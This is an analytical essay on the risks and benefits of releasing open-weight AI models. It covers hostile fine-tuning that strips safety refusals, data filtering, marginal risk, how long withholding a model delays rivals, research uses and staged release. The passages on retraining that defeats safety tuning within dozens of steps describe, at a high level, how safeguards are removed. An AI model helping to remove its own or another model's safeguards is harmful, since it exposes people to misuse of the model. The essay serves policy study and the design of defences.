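Anyone with a model's weights can retrain it to answer harmful requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that hostile retraining has consistently defeated the leading methods of safety tuning and "unlearning", which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge, within dozens of steps (rounds of small adjustments to the weights). Researchers who propose new defences often report that these survived thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

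People share the models they have altered. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The total number of altered models is higher, because these counts cover only one type of alteration. But many of the listings may be versions of the same few originals, and the counts don't show how many people use them or why.

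Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, since it is harder to give a model knowledge it never had. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons. In one experiment, filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

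Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxicity, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when a user supplied a textbook or paper containing the answer. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computer systems without removing the ability to defend them.

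Defenders of imperfect safeguards can point out that such safeguards still stop some people. Artzi compares using them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. The comparison works less well for open weights, because one person who removes the safeguards can share the modified model with others.

The signatories of the letter that Microsoft hosts reply differently, arguing that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety because many researchers can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards, as has happened with open-source software. Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. The comparison with software is also weaker than it looks, because users install a Linux security fix to protect themselves, but a criminal who uses a model to write malware has no reason to switch to a safer version.

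Few developers report checking how their open models behave after tampering. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and for several image and video generators. Only OpenAI reported testing what its model, gpt-oss, could do after hostile retraining. No developer mentioned training a model to resist tampering, though some may have done so without reporting it.

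A developer should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and judge a release by what the model could do without them.

### The harm a release adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with existing models and tools. Suppose, for example, that 2.8% of attempts at some crime succeed with existing tools, and that 3% would succeed with a new model. The release adds 0.2 percentage points. Attributing the full 3% to the model would overstate its effect by a factor of 15.

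But the number of attempts also matters. If the new model makes attempts cheaper, there may be more of them, and with 2,000 attempts instead of 1,000 the number of successes would rise from 28 to 60. Small increases in the success rate can also add up. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so ten releases that each add a negligible 0.2 points could together add two.

The harm that open models have added so far is hard to measure because people run them on their own computers. WYSU reports growing evidence of how people use altered models, but the evidence is anecdotal.

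The best experimental evidence on biology is fairly reassuring. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. But a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and the result may not hold for trained biologists or for the much stronger models of late 2026. The trial also did not measure the effect of releasing weights.

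The risk of harmful sexual images was probably one reason for the restriction on Chameleon, and that harm is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A closed developer can block such requests and ban the users who make them, so the openness of the weights probably matters a good deal here.

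For more capable models, the disagreement is largely over whether attackers or defenders gain more. The letter's signatories say that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers to detect and simulate threats. This is a good argument in cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model to find a flaw and then fix it. Anthropic's counterexample is biology. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, whereas a defence would take years even in the best case. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern that human bodies are a fixed and very vulnerable target. Its author still starts from a strong presumption in favour of open source, and credits it with progress in understanding how models work internally.

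Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective. He therefore thinks a small attack will come first as a warning, and that governments will react to it. He notes that the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed a median of zero people. He also concedes that such attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning.

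A ban after the first attack would also leave the weights already released in circulation. His argument holds only if those models are still closer to the twofold improvement than to the thousandfold one. Casper and colleagues are more cautious than either side and write that it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### What a delay buys

Withholding a model gains time only until somebody else releases an equally good one. In March 2026 Casper and colleagues cited estimates that open-weight models were 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In August, Alexander put the gap at about six months and wrote that it had been that size for several years.

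If the company with the best closed model doesn't publish its weights, everyone will probably still have a model of that standard in six months to a year. That delay is roughly the most the company can achieve by withholding this one model, provided other developers keep releasing theirs at the current pace. A developer whose model is no better than the open ones already available gains no delay by withholding it.

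However, the benefit can recur, because attackers who rely on open weights will always be some months behind if the leading companies withhold every new model. Security researchers told NPR that companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may still have an advantage over such attackers. Alexander makes a similar point about AI that turns against people, arguing that if closed models were safe and open ones dangerous, a lead of about six months would give the closed models time to warn people and help them prepare. Six months is useful for patching software, but much less useful for a biological defence that takes years.

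A longer delay would require many developers, including those in China, to hold back at once. At present each developer decides for itself, with no shared standards, which the Centre for Future Generations criticizes in *Can open-weight models ever be safe*. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own interest in preventing biological attacks, but this is probably the least certain part of his proposal. He also welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Under such an exemption, Perceptron might not have to submit the Isaac models for testing.

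### What researchers gain

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that open weights help research, but few people have studied how. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) studied this in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. They chose eight families of open-weight language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and searched for papers that mentioned them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers. Of about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights (apparently 242 if papers found under more than one family are counted once). They compared these with 137 papers that used closed models.

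They found eight kinds of use. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompting, which means giving the model inputs and studying its outputs. Five other uses were possible only with the weights:

- training a model further on large amounts of new material
- compressing it
- combining it with other models
- modifying it
- measuring how it runs on particular hardware

The remaining two are fine-tuning a model for a particular task and examining its internal workings. Some closed developers allow these, but access is so limited that most of the studies doing either needed the weights. Open weights also make it easier to check results, because once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

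Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 account for 108 of the 258 entries. Much of this research therefore relied on a release policy that Meta later abandoned and then partly restored.

The study cannot show how much research would have been lost without open weights. Some researchers might have trained small models themselves, and closed developers could offer fuller access than they do now. Miller and colleagues chose highly cited papers, which favours prominent work, and did not look at unpublished uses. They studied only language models, so their results may not apply to robotics. Academics contributed to nearly 90% of the papers, but Miller and colleagues think this is probably because academics are more likely to publish. The figure is therefore weak evidence that universities benefit most.

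Most of the models they studied had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and could probably run on a single GPU or a small cluster. Much of the benefit to research therefore came from fairly small models, while Amodei is mainly concerned about the most capable ones. A government could restrict a few very powerful models and leave most of this research untouched. The restriction would still hinder some research, because results from small models may not hold for large ones. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

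Open weights also give researchers less than open science does. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, says that open weights let people run a model but not judge whether to trust it or work out how to improve it. Landay argues that nearly every major advance in the design of modern AI came from published research that others could take apart and build on. One example in the article is mixture-of-experts routing, which Aghajanyan and colleagues extended in MoMa.

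This argument supports the knowledge-sharing Aghajanyan described in 2024 better than it supports releasing weights. It is also largely compatible with the case for restricting releases, since Casper and colleagues themselves call for more openness about research, methods and evaluations.

### Releasing in stages

A *staged release* is an alternative to keeping a model closed or publishing its weights on the first day. The developer gives access in steps and watches for problems before going further. Casper and colleagues describe several possible steps. The developer might start with a small group of testers, then let outsiders fine-tune the model through an interface that it can monitor. If either group finds a serious problem, the developer can still improve the safeguards or decide not to publish the weights.

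More technical options exist, but they are not ready for large models. In split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's machine and part on the developer's server, so nobody else has a complete copy. The constant exchange of data slows the model down, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. Developers can also release a model in encrypted form, so that it works only on inputs they have encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, whereas Isaac 0.5 has 36 billion.

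Staged release is a reasonable compromise, but its last step is as irreversible as any other release. The earlier steps help only if the developer is willing to stop when the tests go badly. A developer that spends six months or more on them may also find that a rival has already released something as good, in which case it will have lost users without protecting many people. That may be partly why none of the documentation Casper and colleagues examined mentions staged deployment as a safety measure.
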